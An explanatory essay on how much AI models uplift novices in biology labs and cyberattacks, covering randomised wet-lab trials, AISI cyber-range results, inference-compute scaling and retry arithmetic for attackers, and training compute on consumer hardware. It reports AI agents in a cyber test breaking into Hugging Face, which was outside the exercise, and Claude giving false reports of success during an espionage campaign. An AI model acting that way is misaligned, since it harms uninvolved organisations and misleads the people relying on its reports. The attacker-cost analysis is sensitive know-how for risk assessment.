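The argument over how much laboratory skill people can put into words leads to a testable prediction. An AI model gives its user explicit knowledge, which it acquired through training compute. If that knowledge is what beginners lack, then beginners with a model should do much better in the laboratory than beginners with only the internet. This difference in performance is called uplift. If the model's advice is right and the beginners using it still fail, they must lack something that advice cannot supply.

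### The Active Site trial

From June to August 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran the largest test of this kind, a randomised trial with 153 beginners in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. One group of 77 could use the internet and the newest large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so refusals should not have held the AI group back much.

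About four in five participants were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects, but nobody had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks they had 39 sessions of four hours each. They received a goal for each task, safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. They had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

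Three of the five tasks formed a core series that stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that cannot copy itself. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
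| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

On the trial's main measure, shown in the last row, the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group. But only nine people succeeded, five in the internet group and four in the AI group. If one of those five had failed and one more person in the AI group had succeeded, the AI group would have led by 6.5 percent to 5.3 percent. The ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore about equally compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chances by three-quarters and with AI multiplying them by two and a half.

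Hong and colleagues sized the trial on the assumption that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would finish, many more than did. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent for those groups. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The same few people also tended to succeed at everything. Participants had to succeed with cells before they could try to produce a virus, so completing the core sequence came down to the virus and DNA tasks. If success at one had been unrelated to success at the other, the expected completion rates would have been:

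Internet only: 0.12 × 0.18 ≈ 2.2%

Internet and AI: 0.18 × 0.16 ≈ 2.9%

The actual rates were about three times and nearly twice as high. The main result seems to have depended on a handful of unusually able people, who were assigned to their groups by chance.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. It estimates that AI help multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit is about 86 percent. They devised this analysis after the trial, when they knew how few people had finished. It is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, since analysts who choose a method afterwards have more freedom to find a pattern. But it is reasonably good evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold gain.

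The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 individual steps that the team tracked, although these results are far from independent because the same people performed the steps. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of the AI group and 63 percent of the internet group grew cells successfully.

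### What the beginners found useful

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The AI group still used the models heavily, sending an average of 23 prompts a day. But between the second week and the eighth, its members came to think the models were helping them less, while people in the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

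Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey sterile technique, or the look of healthy cells, better than text does. If so, a good deal of skill that is hard to write down can still be shown, as when a biologist who can't describe a healthy culture photographs one instead.

The trial also suggests that people can learn some of this skill without a teacher. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera describes biology as an apprenticeship, in which people learn by failing repeatedly beside someone experienced. Her example is pipetting, the routine transfer of small amounts of liquid, which students sometimes try more than 50 times before it works. Yet without a teacher, 78 percent of the internet group eventually met the trial's standard for accurate pipetting, and more than half learned to keep human cells alive. Hong and colleagues had expected the cell task to be hard because people usually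 learn it from a mentor.

Because participants had unlimited attempts, these successes fit Olvera's point about repeated failure better than her point about mentors. But on the harder tasks, more than four in five people in each group failed to assemble the DNA or produce the virus.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Several commentators attributed participants' failures in the laboratory to a lack of practical skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked this explanation against the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. The task began with a problem that needed no laboratory work, which was to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and a suitable method for joining them.

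In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials had asked for the correct ones, yet only 12 completed the task. That seemed to put most of the failures at the bench. But many of the 56 had asked for wrong pieces as well as right ones and then used the wrong ones. By the notebooks' account of each person's last attempt:

- 27 used the wrong pieces.
- 4 used the right pieces with the wrong method.
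- 29 used the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of these succeeded.

Of the 48 people who failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked, and the other 17 had a workable one. The models had often given wrong advice at the first step, which is a failure of explicit knowledge. If all 60 participants had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan may also have been more careful workers.

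This result supports both sides of the dispute over tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that a beginner cannot spot the errors in a model's instructions, and here dozens of beginners evidently did not. But better models can remove this obstacle without anyone becoming more skilled. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The 17 who failed despite having a workable plan are better evidence that a lack of hands-on skill is a barrier, though even they might have succeeded with better advice on what had gone wrong.

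### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, and the other five could use only the internet. In a three-day task, participants tried to get common laboratory bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Anyone who failed could try once more.

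On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without, and chemical tests confirmed the product for three and two of them, respectively. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least as large as four against three would appear by chance half the time, and one at least as large as the first-attempt gap would appear about one time in four.

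The comparison is also weaker because experts gave brief guidance to anyone who got stuck. This was sensible for a pilot meant to teach researchers how to run such studies, but nobody knows how many people in either group would have finished alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues also concluded that the task was too easy to reveal much uplift, since most people without AI could complete it. The Active Site trial had the opposite problem, because its core sequence was so hard that almost nobody finished it with or without AI.

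The observers' notes are more informative than the scores. They show that a model with extensive knowledge of biology can still give wrong instructions for the equipment in front of its user. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Volunteers found the voice and video distracting and went back to text. With o1 this problem seemed to go away, but users complained that reading its long answers slowed their work.

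Romero-Severson and colleagues say only that their results are consistent with uplift. In a summary, Los Alamos National Laboratory states that the findings show ways AI can improve novices' skills for both beneficial and malicious purposes, but ten people are too few to support that stronger claim.

### Larger gains on a screen

AI help made a much bigger difference when the tasks needed no laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested beginners on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, some worked on for up to 13 hours. SecureBio and the data company Scale AI ran the study jointly, using models from about the same period as the Active Site trial.

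Average accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half, from about 5 percent with the internet alone to over 17 percent with AI. That factor is the right number to compare with the bench estimate of 1.4, because the study's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is an odds ratio.

The gain is convincingly large, but it rests on fewer people than the number of tests suggests. Ten people without a science background answered the written tests, and 47 with a science background did the longer programming tasks. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two February studies, counts both as randomised trials, but the ten alternated between working with and without AI. Some participants had tested AI models before, so they may have been better at using them than most beginners.

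Beginners using AI often did worse than the models alone. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49 percent, beginners with AI scored 25 percent, and experts with only the internet scored 33 percent. On a test about human pathogens, beginners with AI scored 41 percent, the same as the average model alone. Experts scored 31 percent, and beginners with the internet scored 10 percent. Beginners with AI clearly beat the best model only on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, and that lead is doubtful because a few of them had found questions from the test online.

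A beginner using a model that can give the correct answer still has to ask the right question and recognise the right reply. About half of the AI users expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. In a written test, a beginner may do best by copying the model's answer.

AI showed no benefit on one set of problems, a long virology exercise on which beginners scored 58 percent without AI and 53 percent with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone had received the scientific paper that the exercise was based on, so they didn't need AI's help to find the relevant literature. If so, much of the uplift elsewhere came from locating explicit knowledge quickly. The exercise also had technical faults, including a section missing from the instructions, so its result is weak evidence.

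### From a model's score to a finished experiment

Together, the studies show two separate gaps between a model's abilities and what its users achieve. First, beginners using a model can score lower than the model does alone, as on the molecular biology test. Second, a model's skill at answering questions may not enable beginners to do the laboratory work. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation whose researcher Luca Righetti was a senior author of the Active Site trial. A few months later, most beginners with access to o3 still could not assemble a piece of DNA.

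Part of the explanation is that experts write the test questions, using the correct technical terms and including the relevant details. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks in November 2026, adds that many existing tests use charts and images chosen for publication, whereas ordinary laboratory work produces ambiguous images and conflicting results.

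Better models should shrink the first loss, because users can ask less careful questions and have fewer mistakes to catch. They can also shrink the second to the extent that it comes from bad advice, as it did in the DNA task. The remaining loss would come from weak manual skill and observation, which neither bench trial measured separately. A trial could measure it by giving one group a correct plan and a human expert to answer questions, then counting how often its members still failed.

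### Newer models and whole programmes

The models tested in both bench trials are now old. METR notes that developers released four new frontier models during the eight weeks of the Active Site trial. The study cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, so such results will usually describe models that people have stopped using. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from the release of any particular model.

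As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a bench trial with 2026 models. The closest evidence is the SecureBio and RAND finding that newer models avoid some of the errors that misled participants. This is a good reason to expect more uplift now than in 2025, but it doesn't measure that uplift, because correct advice at the first step would only have sent more people on to the later steps. Most of the people who had a workable plan failed at those steps too.

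Forecasters expected the danger to rise less than proportionally with beginners' success. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift. They presumably thought that beginners with AI were only one of several possible sources of an outbreak, or that beginners lacked more than laboratory skill.

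The trial left out much of the work of a real weapons programme, which made the participants' work easier. They did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did each task separately without combining the results into one project. But each person worked alone for 156 hours, while a determined team could divide the work and continue for years. These differences affect the completion rates of both groups in the trial, and it is hard to say whether they would make AI help more or less valuable. Models might be good at planning and at tracing faults from one stage to the next, although Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of Stepnogorsk suggests that they would be least useful for those tasks.

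### Help for people who already have skills

The trials enrolled beginners, but help for trained people may matter more. In the ten-stage model, the same help made far more difference to an actor who was strong at every other stage. A biologist who is competent in the lab can also judge which of an AI's suggestions make sense, so bad advice should do less damage.

No comparable bench trial of trained people seems to exist. METR explains that trained people are harder to recruit, that success is harder to define in novel research than in an established procedure, and that the work would need closer oversight. Most of the evidence therefore comes from AI developers, who have tested what skilled people can plan on paper with the developers' own models and published the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

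*RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a trial in which participants wrote virology protocols with AI help. Those using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, and none produced a complete protocol. In a second trial, on planning a catastrophic attack, graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. The model alone scored 57 percent on a virology troubleshooting test on which experts score 22 percent, so in 2026 there was still a gap between a model's test score and its users' results.

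Among participants who used earlier Anthropic models, those with Claude Opus 4.5 made 5.6 critical errors and those with the newer Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6. The number of errors evidently varies by about one for reasons other than the model's ability, perhaps because the participants differed. The improvement with Mythos Preview is not much larger than this variation.

Because a later model had powerful capabilities, Anthropic released it as Claude Mythos 5 and as Claude Fable 5, the version for general use. That decision concerned the model's capabilities in general, so it does not show how much the model helps biologists. Newer models are not always more capable. For example, Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model.

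These are Anthropic's findings about its own models. The company has commercial reasons to present the models as both capable and safe enough to sell, so the direction of any bias is unclear. A bigger problem is that graders marked written plans rather than laboratory work. Someone with a plan free of critical errors would still have to do the bench work. A trained person might do that well, but the beginners in the Active Site trial mostly did not.

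### Robots in place of hands

If the remaining barrier is manual skill, a laboratory robot might do the work instead. The PCR machine did something similar for one technique, and companies and universities are now trying to automate much longer stretches of ordinary research.

Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a project in which an OpenAI model designed experiments and robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran them. The project produced an improved reaction mixture that is now on sale. In one case the model specified a negative amount of water. The company's robot technicians noticed and ran the experiments at a slightly larger total volume. This fix was easy, but it required someone who understood the work.

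A system built by researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden connected more of the steps. It generated 1,933 hypotheses about brewer's yeast, tested a selection with robots, and used the results to refine later questions, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them*. Because the researchers did not trust a language model to reason freely, they first assembled about 60,000 established facts about yeast and had a separate program search them for logical patterns. They used the language model mainly to design the tests and turn them into instructions for the machines. People still did some of the physical work and decided what the system could investigate.

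AI can also improve a procedure without replacing the person who carries it out. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that changes suggested by its GPT-5 model made one DNA-assembly procedure 79 times more efficient. This is the developer's own claim, and skilled staff presumably tested the suggestions. Even so, the result contrasts sharply with the Active Site trial, where AI users did no better than the internet group at a task of the same general type.

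A laboratory with robots still has to decide what to do next, and making those decisions is much of what an experienced scientist contributes. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 such decisions taken from real laboratory records. The researchers gave each agent the evidence available at the time, withheld the laboratory's decision, and graded the agent's proposed next step against 20 or more yes-or-no criteria. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria.

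The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint showed that they often had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it. The beginners who used AI models had a similar difficulty, although in this test the agents answered without a human intermediary. The scores may understate the agents' ability, since a laboratory's actual decision was not necessarily the only good one. The test comes from a company, Gamow Labs, and each agent attempted each task only once.

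In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) explains why progress may be slower in biology than in mathematics. A program can generate huge numbers of possible answers to a math problem and check each one almost for free. In biology, each test takes time and money and answers only part of the question. More compute produces more ideas to test but does not make cells grow faster. Zitnik describes the loop from hypothesis to experiment and back as still often anecdotal, although laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems.

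For now, automation mostly shifts the need for skill from the person who wants an experiment to the organisation that runs the machines. Since March 2026, Ginkgo has let researchers anywhere submit experiments to its automated laboratory, at prices from $39 a run. The US Department of Energy is paying for a 97-robot laboratory in Washington State that should open by 2030. Customers of such laboratories can order experiments without manual laboratory skill, but they have to give the operator instructions that its staff can read.

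## Cyberattacks, where AI computing can stand in for human skill

Even an automated laboratory needs materials, machines and staff who can interpret a customer's instructions, but breaking into a computer network does not. An attacker sends commands, and an AI model can do the same if it runs inside software that carries out each command and returns the result. Developers call such a model an agent.

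Someone growing cells may wait days to find out that an experiment has failed, and may never learn why. A computer usually responds to a command within seconds, often with a message about what went wrong. A failed attempt uses up no materials, so an agent needs only more computing to try again. Even one retry per stage greatly improved the odds in the ten-stage example, and an agent can often make many more.

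These advantages did little for people who had to do the work themselves on a chatbot's advice. RAND tested people on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading chatbots of August 2025 gave no statistically significant uplift. Even participants with technical backgrounds almost never solved the harder challenges in the eight hours they had. The researchers later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic agent, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The instructions contained no real knowledge of cybersecurity, and people stepped in only when the agent got stuck.

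The models in the later test were newer, and they used the computer directly instead of through a beginner. The comparison doesn't separate the two effects, but beginners in the biology studies often scored below the model they were using, so removing the person probably explains part of the gain. The person can't yet be replaced as easily in a laboratory.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Capture-the-flag challenges mostly test one skill at a time, while a real attack requires many steps in sequence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, therefore builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The AI agent starts with access to the network, which is small and weakly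 defended.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solutions. Claude Mythos Preview finished in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten.

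Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement well. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same chance of success, the newer one would still do at least this much better by chance nearly one time in five. But the newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

Small gains at each step also multiply, as in the ten-stage example. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate per step from about 96.3 to 98.4 percent would double the chance of finishing from 30 to 60 percent.

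### How success rises with inference compute

AISI let each attempt at The Last Ones use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. For any one model, the token count roughly measures inference compute. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the range with a budget below 30 million tokens.

On a set of narrower tasks, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used:

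success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Here b is the gain from each doubling of the budget, and both a and b depend on the model and the tasks. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That is 25 times the budget, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. Another 25 points would require 25 times as many tokens, or 1.25 billion. The formula must eventually fail, since a success rate cannot exceed 100 percent.

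Despite these diminishing returns, more computing is still cheap for an attacker. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs on the narrower tasks cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Even 25 times $60 would be only $1,500.

AISI found that agents need more tokens for harder cyber and software tasks. The number of tokens grows with the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Tasks that take a person an hour need millions of tokens, and tasks that take a week need billions.

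Longer runs seem to help most when the agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it behaves correctly. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested models on seven benchmarks, two of them for cyber skills. On the narrower cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On a set of difficult medical conversations, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only about 0.3 points out of 100. The cyber agents had an advantage, because the testing software told them whether they had reached the goal, which real attackers can often but not always tell.

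### Five attempts instead of one

An attacker can also use extra compute to start again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.3, as in the first Mythos Preview result, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. Someone who can pay for five runs is therefore likely to succeed with a model that usually fails. But this estimate of p is very rough, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with any value from about 0.07 to 0.65. The chance of at least one success in five could be anywhere from about 0.3 to more than 0.99.

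Attempts may also not be independent, because a model may fail for the same reason each time. AISI's ten attempts were all on one network, presumably reset each time. Suppose instead that a model can always break into 30 percent of companies' networks and never into the rest. Its average success rate is again 0.3, but five attempts on any one company are no better than one.

Real defenders can also react. Suppose that half of all failed attempts alert a security team, which then shuts the attacker out permanently. If each attempt has a 0.3 probability of success, the probability that at least one of five succeeds falls from 0.83 to about 0.46, and further attempts add almost nothing. More compute can't make up for this, so the attacker needs a model that is more likely to succeed on the first attempt or whose attempts are harder to detect.

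A failed attempt can sometimes make the next one easier. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model build on progress another model had made on the same system, which saved time and money. An organisation that only partly cleans up after an intrusion could give a later attacker the same help.

Each attempt also has to be long enough. Five runs of 20 million tokens use the same total as one run of 100 million, but since no model finished The Last Ones with under 30 million, all five would probably fail. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing a large budget among ten separate attempts improved the average score on each of their five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, but newer models gained less. On a set of advanced mathematics problems, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

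The AI security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on the narrower tasks, suggests measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high at small budgets because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again because failing agents keep spending after making a fatal mistake. An attacker who knew which budget gave the lowest cost per success could save money by abandoning a run at that point and starting another.

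### The trend in task length

AISI also estimates the longest cyber tasks that models can complete in 80 percent of attempts, measured by the time a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the estimate was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The length would multiply by about 2.8 each year at the slower rate and by about 5.9 at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and in May AISI could not yet say whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

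The figures for the newest models are especially uncertain, because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more and none longer than 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the full set of tasks and used estimates for the rest. It also limited each run to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, so the models performed well below what they could do. AISI estimates that with 50 million tokens, the task length for the leading models rises from roughly 2 hours to 14.

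### Better models or longer runs

That last comparison gives a rough estimate of how much model progress extra compute can replace. Going from 2 hours to 14 is a sevenfold increase, or about 2.8 doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, using 20 times as much inference compute had the same effect as about 13 months of model progress, or less if progress has sped up since. Over this range, an attacker with an older model could partly catch up by running it for longer.

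Adding compute stops working on harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress on The Last Ones well before it had used 100 million tokens. Across most of their benchmarks, newer models did better mainly because they could solve harder tasks and did so more consistently. Newer models also gained more from large budgets than older ones did, so extra compute widened the gap between them.

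AISI's newest range shows the difference between models most clearly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The network took five months to design, build and secure. The table takes success counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

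| Model | Successful runs, out of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Better models first make the task possible and then make it cheaper. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with a vastly larger budget, but nothing suggests that a few more runs would have been enough. GPT-6 Astra did succeed, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed only about two-fifths as much money.

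For this kind of attack, the model is the scarce resource. Inference compute can replace many hours of a skilled person's work, but only if the model is good enough, and then the compute is cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, at roughly $2.30 per million. At that price, a billion tokens, enough for a task that would take a person most of a week, would cost about $2,300. That may be no cheaper than a specialist's wages, but the attacker doesn't have to find a specialist willing to break the law and keep quiet about it.

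The shortage of good enough models may be temporary. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*, AISI thinks open-weight models could have comparable cyber abilities in 2027.

### OpenAI's Critical designation

On 1 September 2026, three months before AISI published the Zero Energy results, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. Its earlier models had reached only the level below, High. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

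- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and develop working ways to exploit them.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish.

In August OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out this level. It changed its assessment after more automated tests and expert-led trials, in which Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. It also reported that, on one set of recent flaws, Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens.

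OpenAI was judging its own product against its own definition. A reputation for powerful models may attract customers, but OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release and restricted its most advanced cyber features, so the announcement was not simply advertising. Zero Energy has since provided some outside evidence. The behaviour AISI observed included forming hypotheses, running experiments and building tools. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report, describes this behaviour as support for OpenAI's assessment. It bears mostly on the second condition. The first concerns many real systems, so a single simulated network can't establish it.

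### Absent defenders and human operators

The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but nobody monitored the network or responded to intrusions. It had no real users or cloud services, and a configuration error gave the agents more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI had also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer might not get the same results.

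The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Larger budgets, better supporting software or a person guiding the agent could improve the results. But the findings are a floor only for this network, and the same models could do much worse against a competent security team. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's adviser on cyber defence, says the results are not proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or evidence that it could evade a capable security team. He also thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks.

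*AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested AI systems on a separate set of simulated networks, gives some reason to expect that such systems would struggle against defenders. The systems completed a fair share of the tasks, but their results varied between repeated runs. When the network had defences, they also fell for decoys and left warning signs. These results date from June 2026, before the release of Astra, so newer models may be more careful.

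In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude to carry out most of the operation, but people still did important parts of the work. They chose the targets, and they had to check Claude's results, partly because its reports of success were sometimes false. Choosing a target requires knowing which organisation has something worth stealing. AISI's ranges don't test this because they give the agent both the network and the goal.

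AI agents can attack a real organisation that nobody told them to attack. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and was not part of the exercise. An agent that picked its own targets would be of little use for espionage, which depends on getting particular information from a particular place.

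## Training AI models and running them on consumer hardware

In the cyber tests, an attacker most needed a good enough model. Someone who lacks one can train it or get a copy of somebody else's. Training a leading model takes a skilled team and more computing power than almost anyone can pay for, but running a finished one can take as little as a gaming PC.

### GPT-4 on one gaming card

OpenAI has never said how much compute it used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's largest estimate for any training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Other companies have probably exceeded that since, because the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

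Suppose that one gaming card does 40 trillion (4 × 10¹³) useful operations per second. This is an assumption, not a measurement. The best cards can exceed it at the low precision that AI training uses, but in a real run part of the hardware always stands idle. Repeating GPT-4's training would then take:

2 × 10²⁵ FLOP ÷ 4 × 10¹³ FLOP per second = 5 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 16,000 years

Grok 4 would take about 400,000 years. The wartime arithmetic at Los Alamos would take a similar card about a microsecond.

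Nobody would repeat GPT-4's training exactly, because developers keep finding better algorithms and better data, and the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. If C is the original requirement, r the card's speed and g the factor by which the requirement falls each year, the time needed after t years is:

time = C ÷ (r × gᵗ)

If the training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the 16,000 years would shrink to about 65 after five years, or to about two if it falls sixfold a year. Epoch AI's statistical analysis of leading models found that it falls about sixfold a year.

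### Why the efficiency estimates are uncertain

A twofold difference in the yearly rate compounds to a 32-fold difference after five years, so the answer depends heavily on a number nobody knows well. The table shows some of Epoch AI's estimates. The last column is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
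|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 used a fifth of GPT-4's compute and scored 20 points higher, so the compute needed to match GPT-4 must have fallen more than fivefold in under three years. The table doesn't show how much more, and comparing models with equal scores doesn't either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the updated DeepSeek-R1 scored the same and came out three months apart, but one took an estimated eight times as much compute as the other. The requirement surely didn't fall eightfold in three months. Differences between companies and errors in the estimates can easily hide the yearly trend.

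Epoch AI labels its training compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch sometimes infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Figures inferred this way can't be used to study how scores depend on compute.

Even a correct average rate might not apply to someone with one graphics card. Some improvements, such as the transformer design behind modern language models, save a larger share of the compute in large training runs than in small ones. Other savings come from training on the output of a stronger model, which someone else must already have built. Newer models also use more compute to answer a question, which offsets part of the saving in training.

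### Memory and links between chips

The calculation also assumes that arithmetic is the only limit, but a single card would run out of memory first. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 3.6 trillion bytes. A top gaming card has 32 billion bytes of memory, so just holding the model would take more than 110 cards. Training also requires storing corrections and running averages for each parameter. With a common method, this brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter, which would fill 900 cards. One card could fetch the data from a disk piece by piece, but it would spend nearly all its time waiting for it.

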